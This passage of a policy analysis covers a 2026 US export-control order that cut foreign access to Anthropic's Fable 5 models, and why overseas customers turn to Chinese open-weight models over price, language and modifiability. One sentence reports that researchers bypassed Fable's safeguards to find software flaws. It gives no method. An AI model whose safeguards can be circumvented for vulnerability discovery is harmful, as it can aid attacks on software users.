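In June 2026, the US government gave ordinary foreign customers a reason to worry too. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

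The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could have got from a Chinese model.

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. It got approval for a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, the government had still not published its framework for such decisions, Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with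 foreign governments. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

For a customer in Jakarta, this meant losing access to Fable and then facing uncertainty. It added no compliance burden, because no paperwork would have restored access. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States, and named France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as well as Chinese models.

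The best-documented official response in the three regions came from Singapore. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access to the most advanced models. It planned to keep access to a range of models from several providers, and did not mention Chinese ones. The ministry was fairly relaxed because it thought capable models were already available for most uses. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, a commentary from the Singapore university SUTD, treats the episode as a serious warning but not a reason to retreat from global AI.

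No government or company in the three regions appears to have said publicly that it moved to a Chinese model because of the order. But investors expected some customers to move. Shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, though the company had also just released a new model.

The order was a poor test of how customers respond to losing a model they depend on, because Fable had been available to them for only three days. They could also fall back on Anthropic's older models, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said would stay available. DeepSeek's newest model was then roughly as good as American models from February and March, so a customer who wanted the best remaining option would probably have stayed with an American company.

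That was less true a month later. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, matched leading American models on several benchmarks. American developers could now lose more customers in a longer withdrawal.

### Price, language and the freedom to modify

US limits on models cannot explain how Chinese models took the lead, because that happened almost a year before the June order. The AI Diffusion Rule is also a poor explanation, because it left customers free to use American models over the internet, and BIS had stopped enforcing it by the time Chinese models took the lead. South Korea was in the rule's top tier, yet the share of its new models built on Chinese ones rose from 22% in 2025 to 49.3% in the first eight months of 2026. The June order might have contributed to the last part of that rise, but confirming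 this would require monthly figures.

Price is a more obvious reason. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. If the ministry's chatbot gave 100,000 answers a day of 300 tokens each, the output would cost about $38,000 a year from DeepSeek and $550,000 from Anthropic. But the ministry does not need Fable 5 to answer questions about pensions, and older or smaller American models cost much less.

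Bright Simons, an analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, says in Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek* that Africans cannot afford expensive alternatives to open-source AI, "so you have to go to [Meta’s] Llama or Chinese options". On his account, price rules out the closed American models, and easier US terms would not change that.

The quality of their models in local languages has helped American companies in some countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links rising AI use in South Korea and Japan to improvements in OpenAI's models. It also notes that models have improved on a test in 14 languages, including Arabic, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. A closed American model may satisfy a customer who needs one of these languages.

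For a language with few speakers, a government may have to train the model further itself, and it usually wants the weights to do so. Open weights also let public institutions adapt a model to local data under their own laws, according to Hugging Face (2026). The results can still be modest. SEA-LION, for example, lags well behind the best international models, according to Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda*.

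American companies release open models too, but they mostly keep their best ones closed, while comparable Chinese models are mostly open. This is largely a commercial choice, and BIS could not reverse it by relaxing its rules. US chip controls may have influenced Chinese developers' choice, though, because a developer without enough accelerators to serve foreign customers can still win users by letting them run its models on their own chips. Beijing also has political reasons to encourage open releases. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi promoted AI as an "international public good" and launched an organisation for cooperation on it. Many analysts see the organisation as a rival to a US-led coalition.

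### From Chinese models to Chinese chips and clouds

Free models could matter far more to the substitution argument than their revenue suggests if their users later buy Chinese cloud services or chips, as they plausibly might. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, off the download sites, so a company that outgrows the free versions may sign up for Alibaba's cloud. DeepSeek plans to build an Ascend data centre, so it has good reason to make its models run well on those chips, and other Ascend buyers would benefit from that work.

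Most of Alibaba's European customers came for its AI models, which offers some support for this, but there is no sign yet that they have also moved their databases to its cloud. In Malaysia, Skyvast planned to run a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips, but it is known to have installed only one server.

K2 Think was built on Qwen, a Chinese model, but this did not lead G42 to Chinese hardware. G42 had removed its Huawei hardware before it helped build K2 Think, ran the model on chips from the American company Cerebras, and kept buying from Nvidia. The university based the next version of K2 Think on its own model instead of Qwen. Nvidia still dominates the hardware that runs open models worldwide, according to daily.dev.

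Nvidia's dominance is weaker evidence than it seems. Huawei has had almost no Ascend chips to sell abroad, so users of Chinese models could not have switched to them in large numbers even if they had wanted to. Users could have moved to Alibaba's cloud, but Alibaba does not appear to publish how many of its cloud customers started with a downloaded model.

Even if Huawei's customers use DeepSeek more than other organisations do, DeepSeek may not have led them to Huawei. Huawei has promoted DeepSeek in Africa, so a ministry with a Huawei data centre may have chosen the model because of its hardware supplier. Knowing which they adopted first would help settle this. Once Huawei has spare chips to sell, researchers could also compare organisations that already run Qwen or DeepSeek on American hardware with similar ones that run Gemma or Llama. If both groups buy Huawei's Ascend chips at about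 the same rate, the choice of model probably has little effect on the choice of chip.
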